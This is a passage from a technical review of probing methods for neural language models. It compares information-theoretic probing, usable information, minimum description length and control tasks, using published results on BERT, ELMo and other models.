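The gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals I(T;R|c(R)), the information about T that R adds once c(R) is known. Pimentel and colleagues criticised control tasks and proposed control functions as an alternative, but Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent.

Nobody can calculate the two entropies directly, so Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe on each kind of vector and subtracted one loss from the other. Each loss includes its probe's own error, and the errors need not cancel:

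estimated gain = G + (error of the control probe) − (error of the BERT probe).

They used a multilingual version of BERT and took the pretrained fixed word vectors from fastText. For every estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with a random number of layers, width and dropout rate (a setting that limits overfitting), and reported the test loss of the MLP with the lowest validation loss. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, which means naming the grammatical relation, such as subject or object, between a word and the word it depends on. For dependency labelling, the probe received the vectors of both words.

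The table gives losses in bits and estimated gains as a percentage of H(T).

| Language | Training words (part of speech) | BERT loss (part of speech) | fastText loss (part of speech) | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
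| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 8.0% |

On parts of speech, BERT beat the fixed word vectors in only five of the eleven languages. The estimated gain was negative in the other six, although the true gain can't be negative if BERT's vector identifies the word.

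The Turkish result gives a minimum for the probe's error. The BERT probe lost 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe. By the formula, the BERT probe's error equals 0.13 bits plus the true gain plus the fastText probe's error, and the last two terms can't be negative. So at least 0.13 of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits of loss, more than a third, came from the probe family or its training. Chance in the test set is unlikely to explain the difference, since the two probes scored 92% and 95% on about 10,000 words. A researcher who had tried 50 MLPs and found nothing better than 0.36 bits might well have attributed the loss to BERT's representation.

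A shortage of labels probably contributed, but it can't be the whole story. Finnish had more than 160,000 training words and a negative gain, while Marathi had 3,000 and a positive one. (The Marathi test set had only 412 words, so that gain is very uncertain.)

Another control, in which Pimentel and colleagues assigned each word a fixed random vector, gives a larger error. A random vector identifies its word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the random vectors hold at least as much information as the fastText ones. Yet in Turkish the probe lost 0.81 bits on the random vectors and 0.23 on fastText. At least 0.58 of those 0.81 bits must therefore be the probe's error. A random vector is no use to the probe for a word that isn't in the training set, whereas fastText gives similar words similar vectors.

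If a representation contains the information, more labels should help the probe find it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on datasets ranging from a single example to a language's whole treebank. The results for random vectors slowly approached those for fastText as the data grew, most clearly in English.

BERT did better on dependency labels, with a gain in every language and a maximum of 12.2% in English. That figure is the largest estimate obtained, not a limit on what BERT contains, because the true gain could exceed the estimate by as much as the BERT probe's error, which is unknown. Pimentel and colleagues' own formulas therefore don't support their summary that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than the baseline.

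### Complete information explains too little

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective too, again ignoring rounding. The equal-information theorem therefore applies to untrained networks, which by this measure hold as much information about grammar as trained ones. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. With perfect probes, BERT's gain over the word alone would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label. That amount is a property of the language and would be the same for any injective network.

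Sutter and colleagues tested what happens when the method for reading a representation is powerful enough to come close to this ideal. They used a relative of probing that tests whether a network follows a given algorithm. It learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the value of a variable between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. With an eight-layer non-linear map, a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every training checkpoint, including the one with random weights, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, so only these weaker maps distinguished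 a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the information in a whole layer can only stay the same or fall with depth. At a single position it can rise, because attention brings in information from other tokens. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) describes how estimates from linear probes often peak in the middle layers, and attributes their shortfall from the true value to the probes' limited capacity. When the probe receives the whole layer, the rise to this peak can't come from new information, but the network may have made the same information easier for a linear probe to use.

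The strongest version of the argument, that a plateau shows only how good the probe is, goes too far. In the Turkish experiment, the same search over 50 MLPs gave a loss of 0.81 bits on random vectors and 0.23 bits on fastText vectors, even though the random vectors held at least as much information. The labels and the method of choosing a probe were the same, so the difference came from the form of the vectors.

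Pimentel and Cotterell trace the problem to the definition of mutual information, which assumes an observer who already knows the true probability of every label given every representation. With unlimited data and computation, they write, pretrained networks would be pointless, because a probe could learn the task from the text. Real probes have to learn from limited data, so processing the text first can help them a great deal, but it can also hurt. With very few labelled examples of English dependency relations, probes on BERT and two similar models overfitted, and so did worse than a predictor that ignored the vectors and used only label frequencies. Probes on fastText still did better than that predictor.

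Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract a property, instead of how much information the representation holds or how large the probe is. They don't offer a measure of ease, and they warn that counting a probe's layers won't provide one, since an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough.

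## The case that a plateau measures how easily the information can be used

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying how easily a probe can extract a property, and other researchers proposed several ways to measure this. All of these measures treat a ceiling as a fact about a representation and a stated probe family together, and some also include the amount of labelled data. On this view, nobody can say how much information a layer holds about parts of speech without specifying the probe family.

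### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu and colleagues, takes the definition of mutual information and replaces the ideal predictor with the best member of a stated family V:

H_V(T|R) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(t|r) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here f(t|r) is the probability that the probe f assigns to label t given r, and H_V(T) is the smallest loss without the representation. The difference is V-information, or usable information. The family must include probes that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

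H_V(T|R) is B in the four-part split of a probe's loss. For linear and MLP probes, H_V(T) equals H(T), so usable information is H(T) − B. This is less than the mutual information by B − H(T|R), the part of the loss caused by the probe family's limits.

In the XOR example, the best linear probe has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information for linear probes is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An MLP's loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for MLPs is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all of the mutual information. On the third view, the linear probe result correctly measures what linear probes can get from the two bits, and is wrong only if someone reports it as the mutual information.

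If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to R², so researchers who report the R² of a linear probe are already measuring a form of it. Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the capacity of V.

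### How processing can create usable information

By the data-processing inequality, a layer's output can't have more mutual information with a label than the layer's input has, but it can have more usable information. Suppose a layer computes S = g(R). Any probe f on S is equivalent to a probe on R that computes g and then applies f. If the probe family contains all functions, it contains this combined probe, so R is at least as useful as S. A linear family may not contain it when g is non-linear, so S can be more useful than R to a linear probe.

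For the XOR label, let g add a third activation, the product ab, to the two bits a and b. A linear probe can now compute a + b − 2ab, which is the label. Usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. A linear layer could not have raised the usable information, because a linear probe applied after it is still a linear probe on the original vector.

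Xu and colleagues' main example is encryption, which leaves mutual information intact. For any ordinary language-processing program, an encrypted message contains almost no usable information, and decrypting the message creates usable information. The example also shows that usable information, unlike mutual information, can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptographers rely on functions that they believe are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so fast programs can predict such a function's output from its input far better than its input from its output.

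*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a plainer example. Replacing every possible sentence with a unique number also preserves the mutual information, but nobody would want to train a part-of-speech probe on those numbers. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate.

### Why scores peak in the middle layers

Linear probes often do best in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues report such peaks in language models for sentiment and toxic language. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that identifies true statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and does worse on later layers, where the information "either gets lost or can no longer be separated linearly". The rise before the peak also needs explaining, since a whole layer can't hold more information than the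 one before it.

*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, by Choi, Jung and Watanabe, explains the curve by how the network rearranges the information. As the classes become easier to separate with a linear probe, the probe's estimate gets closer to the true amount of information. The estimate can therefore rise even while the true amount falls. The estimate then falls when later layers rearrange the vectors for some other purpose.

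Choi and colleagues tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters. They cut recordings in six languages into single words, ran each word through the model, and averaged the activations over time. They then trained probes to tell 76 words apart. They used a linear probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and fine-tuning, which amounts to treating all the remaining layers of the network as one large trainable probe.

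The linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. The MLP's estimates were higher, and fine-tuning gave the highest. Choi and colleagues conclude that the later layers keep the word's identity in a non-linear form that the linear probe misses.

The comparison with the MLP is the better evidence for this, because the MLP and the linear probe can read the same averaged vector. Fine-tuning loses its advantage towards the end of the network, and its estimate drops steeply at the last layers, because fewer layers remain to serve as the probe. A layer's average over time can't be computed from the previous layer's average alone, so the average could gain information with depth. Some of the linear probe's rise may therefore come from this added information rather than from better separability.

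The shape of the curve also depended on the labels. The linear probe's estimate showed no mid-layer peak when the task was to identify 99 phonemes (speech sounds) instead of words. The peak in the word task gradually faded when Choi and colleagues made the task easier by dropping the rarer words. The network was the same throughout, so a mid-layer peak can't be a property of the network alone.

They also prove that, for two equally common classes that a linear probe can separate with a margin d, the error of the estimate is less than e^(−d). This supports the idea that better-separated classes give more accurate estimates, but less strongly than it seems to, because d is measured on the probe's output and doubles when the probe's weights are doubled. An unrestricted linear probe can therefore get arbitrarily close to the full bit if there is any gap between the classes. The size of the gap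 matters when something keeps the weights small, such as a penalty or a short training run.

A linear probe's score can also fall and then recover in later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how well a linear probe could identify the token at each layer. The probe did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. The later layers receive only what the middle layers pass on, so the token's identity must have survived somewhere in the middle of the network even though the probe failed to read it.

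### What a representation adds to the word itself

A probe's score may fall partly because a layer loses information that the researcher wasn't trying to measure. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by identifying the word. A layer that discards the word's identity while computing whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence might score lower than the layer before it.

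The usual remedy is to train one probe on the representation R and another on a vector W that depends on the word alone, and subtract the scores. This still penalises R for lacking what W already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues instead give W to both probes. One reads W and R joined end to end, and the other reads W joined to a row of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(R→T | W) = H_V(T|W) − H_V(T|W,R),

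the usable information that R adds for someone who already has W. They call the method conditional probing.

They tried plain subtraction and conditional probing with linear probes on ELMo, a language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two layers that take context into account. For parts of speech, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the result fell from 0.99 to 0.81 bits with plain subtraction and from 1.00 to 0.87 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve contextual layers, plain subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network, and that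 the decline was in information already available from the word alone. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the trend.

The same distinction helps explain the impossible negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues found for BERT in six languages. They used plain subtraction, which is correct for a perfect probe if BERT's vector identifies the word. A perfect probe could then recover from that vector anything the word's own vector would provide, but a real probe may not be able to. Conditional usable information can't be negative, because the best probe can give R zero weight. A badly trained probe could still produce a negative estimate.

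A conditional gain, like the raw R² in Garg's simulated medical studies, has to be compared with its maximum possible value. When the mix of noise changed in those studies, the gain in R² from adding the representation to a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31 but stayed at about 95% of the maximum.

### Charging for the labels that a probe needs

Usable information describes the best probe in the family and leaves out how hard it is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that cost. They imagine that Alice has a set of n representations with their labels, and that Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Their online code works as follows:

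1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a series of stopping points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both of them train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same data, procedure and seed, so they end up with identical probes and Alice never has to send the weights.
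4. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They return to step 3 and repeat until Bob has every label.

The total is the description length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations), for i from 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Nobody actually transmits anything. The researcher trains the probe on larger and larger portions of the data, from 0.1% upwards in Voita and Titov's experiments, and adds up its losses on the block that comes next. In the words of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the code length "sums the probe's loss along its learning curve".

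Suppose that a dataset has 1,600 examples and two equally common labels, and that probes on representations A and B are both 96% accurate once they have trained on all of it. The losses here are invented:

| Labels already sent | Labels in the next block | Loss per label, A | Bits, A | Loss per label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 1.00 | 100 |
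| 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.80 | 320 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.40 | 320 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 350 | | 1,030 |

The final accuracies are equal, but B needs nearly three times as many bits because its probe learned almost nothing from the first few hundred labels.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with part-of-speech labels for about 950,000 words. For comparison, they used a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

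| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, parts of speech (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word only) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. A probe can't guess the random tag of a word it hasn't trained on, so the tag of every word in the vocabulary takes bits to send before the probe can memorise it. With real parts of speech, the probe can apply what it learned from other words. Other researchers had separated the two tasks by searching for a suitably small probe and comparing its accuracy on each (the difference is called selectivity). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random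 tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Code length also separates layers 1 and 2, whose accuracies are so close that their order changed with the random seed. The code for layer 2 is about 20% longer.

In a variant called the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and training removes units that would take more bits to send than they save. For layer 1, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers when predicting parts of speech, compared with 272 and 260 when predicting the random tags. The total code lengths were similar to those of the online code. In these experiments, a property that took few labels to learn also needed only a small probe.

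The method also helps distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, which keep all the information in their input if the equal-information theorem holds for them. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. In a slightly different part-of-speech experiment, the probe's accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For phrase labelling, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6% and the code nearly doubled. Researchers still use the method; for example, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code and control tasks to a time-series model.

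### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

Description length also depends on an arbitrary choice, the number of examples n. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) use a loss-data curve to show this problem in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. The curve plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labelled examples it trained on. An ordinary probe score is the curve's height at one dataset size, and description length is the area under the curve up to that size. The height at infinity gives the mutual information if the probe family is flexible enough. When the curves of two representations cross, which representation is better depends on the dataset size the researcher chooses.

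Their theoretical example extends the XOR case. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in some fixed but unknown set of positions is odd. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that matches the label, say, 90% of the time. A probe on the single bit can be 90% accurate from the start but will never do better, because the representation holds no more information. On the raw string, a probe that solves systems of equations will always be right once it has seen d suitably independent examples. With far fewer examples it does worse than the noisy bit, so a researcher with a small dataset would choose the noisy bit despite its lower ceiling.

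Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, and the compressed code from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the digits.

| Representation | Loss, 60 images | Loss, 31,936 images | Description length, 60 images | Description length, 31,936 images | Images needed for a loss of 0.1 |
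|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 123 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | 94 | 4,898 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder ranks first with 60 images but has the highest loss with 31,936. Its description length on the larger dataset is still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels, because the total includes the early part of the loss curve, where the pixels have high loss. The ranking of ELMo's layers also changes with dataset size. Layer 0 has the shortest code for parts of speech with 461 words and the longest with 474,838.

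Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers fix a target loss ε and count the examples that a probe needs to reach it, as in the last column. A second measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

Σₙ max(L(n) − ε, 0),

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. Ordinary description length grows without limit if the label remains uncertain given the representation, because every further label costs bits however good the probe is. The surplus stops growing once the probe reaches the target. If the probe never gets there, the method reports only a minimum, so a researcher with 60 images learns that the dataset is too small to rank anything. For ELMo, the losses at layers 1 and 2 on the full dataset were 0.08 and 0.09, which looks like a tie. To reach 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 words and layer 2 needed all 474,838.

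Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to unlabeled data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, which they estimate roughly as the area under the learner's loss curve and above its final loss. Such a learner can extract almost no structure from the output of a good pseudorandom generator, even though a short program produced all of it.

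### Choosing the probe family

If a ceiling is always relative to a probe family, the researcher has to justify the family, and the theory doesn't help. Hewitt and colleagues write that the choice should rest on "theory-external reasons", and they note that measuring description length also requires choosing a family. Whitney and colleagues say that their measures, too, still depend on the probe's architecture and training procedure. This is a serious weakness, because a researcher who is free to pick the family can make the same layer look rich in information or empty. *Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that accuracy and simplicity are each easy to game when considered alone, and argues for treating the trade-off between them explicitly.

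Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, try to avoid choosing a probe family by estimating mutual information directly. They turn a sentence's grammatical structure into vectors and estimate how much information these share with BERT's. But their estimator is itself a small MLP trained to tell matching pairs of vectors from mismatched ones, so it still depends on a probe family and can detect only the relationships that this MLP can represent. They also train the estimator and compute the reported estimate on the same data, so some memorised pairs could be counted as information.

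*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) offers a better answer. It proposes that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the representation. This justifies linear probes at the last layer of a language model, since the model's own output step there is linear. For earlier layers of a transformer, the paper suggests an attention head, the component that sets how much each word draws on every other word. The probe is a new head the same size as the model's own, trained so that its attention weights reproduce the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

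They used a deep probe to estimate that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The new head extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, or 90%, with the peak at layer 7, and 25.5 bits from RoBERTa. These percentages are only as reliable as the deep probe's estimate. A more restricted head, similar to the probes in earlier studies, extracted only 23 bits from the best layer. A researcher using that head might have reported a ceiling that doesn't apply to BERT's own components. An untrained copy of BERT gave no comparable result, so the high figures reflect training.

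This shows what an attention head in BERT could extract. Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's existing heads and found none whose attention weights closely resembled syntax trees. The computation might be spread across several heads, and it remains unclear whether BERT uses the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can detect information a network did not need for its training task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which the main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs reached 82.9%.

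Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network from random word vectors on ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%. Accuracy stayed above chance on all three properties they tested, and in a separate experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property that was pure noise with respect to their task. A probe can read a property easily, with few labels and a simple rule, even when the network's task does not require that property.

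## Does a bigger probe read more, or learn the task itself?

When a probe's score stops improving, researchers often try a larger probe. If the score rises, the smaller probe missed some of the information in the representation. But a larger probe can also learn more of the task itself, for example by memorising the usual label of every word it trains on, which makes a high score weaker evidence about how the network organised the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that many researchers still use. They train the same kind of probe on a second task that it can solve only by memorising, and compare the two scores.

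### One random label per word

For part-of-speech tagging, the control task, which Voita and Titov later reused, works like this:

1. Take the sentences and the 45 tags of the real task.
2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often, so that both tasks had about the same mix of tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag everywhere.
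4. Train a probe of the same kind on the same vectors with the random tags, and test it on new sentences.

The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Learning the random tag for "cat" doesn't help the probe predict the tag for "dog", so it has to identify which word each vector belongs to and store a separate tag for each word.

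Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog". Because the possible answers are positions in the sentence and sentences differ in length, the task randomly assigns each word one of three rules instead of a tag: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

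Even a perfect memoriser can't always reach 100%, because some words in the test sentences never occur in the training data. If u is the share of such tokens and a is the accuracy of guessing on them, the highest accuracy a probe can expect on the control task is

(1 − u) + u × a.

For example, the maximum is 97.4% when u = 3% and a = 13%. A smaller training set contains fewer distinct words, which lowers the control task's maximum for any probe. This explains part of the rise in selectivity on parts of speech when Hewitt and Liang cut the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400. They suggest that the real task needs fewer examples than the control task, which is probably also true.

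### Nine probes on one layer

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers (MLP-1 and MLP-2). For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix. The default MLPs had 1,000 units per hidden layer. The second group of probes used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's input and hidden units during training. For the third group, they picked settings by hand that gave high accuracy and high selectivity. All figures are percentages or differences in percentage points.

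| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP-1, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
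| MLP-2, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear or bilinear, hand-picked | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1, hand-picked | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2, hand-picked | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to the version with dropout. The default probe's selectivity is 6.6.)

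Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging varies by half a point across the nine probes, while accuracy on the control task varies by 30 points. Moving from the linear probe to MLP-1 added 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 on the control task. Since the extra capacity was enough to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, a lack of capacity does not explain why tagging accuracy stopped at 97%.

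Shrinking the probes leads to the same conclusion. The hand-picked MLPs for parts of speech had 10 hidden units per layer instead of 1,000. With this change, MLP-1 lost 12.2 points on the control task and 0.1 on the real task. The hand-picked linear probe had a weight matrix of rank 10, so it computed the scores for all 45 tags from ten weighted sums of the activations. It still reached 97.0% accuracy on the real task.

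Although the score stays flat, larger probes make some different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the dataset tags "rental" as an adjective but the linear probes labelled it a noun. The linear probes were better at proper nouns that end in -s. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, perhaps because they combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name. So the MLPs read something that the linear probes missed but lost most of the benefit through new mistakes, which shows that two probes with equal scores may be using different information.

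For dependency edges, by contrast, accuracy rose from 89.0% with the bilinear probe to 92.3% with MLP-1 and 93.9% with MLP-2, so the bilinear probe's ceiling was partly due to the probe's own limits. The best MLP reached 94.7%, which is 5.7 points above the bilinear probe. At least two of those points came from overfitting, because a penalty on large weights raised the bilinear probe's accuracy to 91.0% while keeping it bilinear. Most of the remaining 3.7 points probably reflect patterns that a bilinear probe can't express.

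The gain from the bilinear probe to MLP-1 could come from memorisation. Control accuracy rose by 10.6 points between the two, and memorising how a word usually attaches would also help on new sentences. From MLP-1 to MLP-2, however, accuracy on the real task rose by 1.6 points while control accuracy fell by 1.0, so better memorisation of individual words can't easily explain that second gain.

The dependency results also show why selectivity is a poor guide to a ceiling. The bilinear probe with dropout was by far the most selective, at 16.7, and scored 90.4%. The MLP had a selectivity of only 1.3 but scored 94.7%, so the representation's limit was at least 4.3 points above the selective probe's score. Low selectivity is a reason to discount a high score, because the probe could have relied heavily on memorising. But a highly selective probe is only known to be bad at memorising arbitrary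 labels, and it may also be too weak to extract everything in the vectors.

### Trained layers and an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained network, which ran ELMo's trained word vectors through contextual layers with random weights. Each cell gives accuracy, then selectivity.

| Vectors | Parts of speech, linear | Parts of speech, MLP-1 | Edges, bilinear | Edges, MLP-1 |
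|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 | 79.9 / −4.3 | 86.5 / −9.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 92.5 / −1.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 | 84.5 / 6.2 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

On parts of speech, the MLP scored 97.1% on the untrained layers and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. The linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained layers and 65.2% on the second layer, so word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe that does equally well there probably relies more on something else, such as the context. Training may therefore have taught the second layer something about parts of speech even though the MLP's accuracy didn't rise.

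This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The control task measures how easily a probe could use word identity, not how much the part-of-speech probe did use it. The ranking of the layers also depends on the measure, since selectivity favours layer 2 and the code lengths that Voita and Titov measured favour layer 1. Selectivity goes up when random tags become harder to learn, even if the real tags become slightly harder too.

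The results for dependency edges are more direct evidence on whether a bigger probe learns the task itself. Replacing the bilinear probe with the MLP added 6.6 points on the untrained layers, 5.0 on layer 2 and 2.8 on layer 1. This cut the gap between layer 1 and the untrained layers from 9.8 points to 6.0. In this sense, a bigger probe learns some of the task itself. It can make representations look more alike than a simpler probe would. If several representations plateau at the same score, that score may then reflect how much of the task the probe can learn.

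### Objections to counting memorisation against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues call it a false dichotomy to say that either the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. A probe that predicts labels on new examples must get its information from the vectors, however much computation it does. They would therefore use the most accurate probe and ignore selectivity.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend the dichotomy with the formula for a probe's loss, H(T) − I(T;R) + KL. A low loss can come from a large I(T;R), which is a property of the representation, or from a small KL, which is a property of the probe. This is correct, but it supports Hewitt and Liang less than it seems to, because a probe that learns the task well gets closer to the limit set by the representation and can never pass it. Testing whether a plateau is that limit therefore requires a probe that has learned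 the task, while selectivity matters more for finding out how much of the task's computation the network has already done.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the task loses the ambiguity that makes context useful. The ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's label from the training set and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at looking words up. They question why a probe should be penalised for looking words up, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

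A probe can do much of the real task by looking words up. In *Pareto Probing*, a dictionary built from the training labels reached 86% accuracy on English parts of speech, 83% on Turkish and 72% on Marathi. But choosing selective probes lowered accuracy only slightly in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where an MLP with ten hidden units still reached 97.2%. Real tags are much easier to store than random ones, because words with similar vectors tend to have the same tag. The objection is stronger for dependency edges, where the hand-picked MLP-1 was 1.8 points less accurate than the default one.

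Zhu and Rudzicz argue further that selectivity and the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues, which change the representation instead of the labels, are nearly the same criterion. Let C be the control label, and measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy. The loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task is

[H(C) − I(C;R) + KL_C] − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL].

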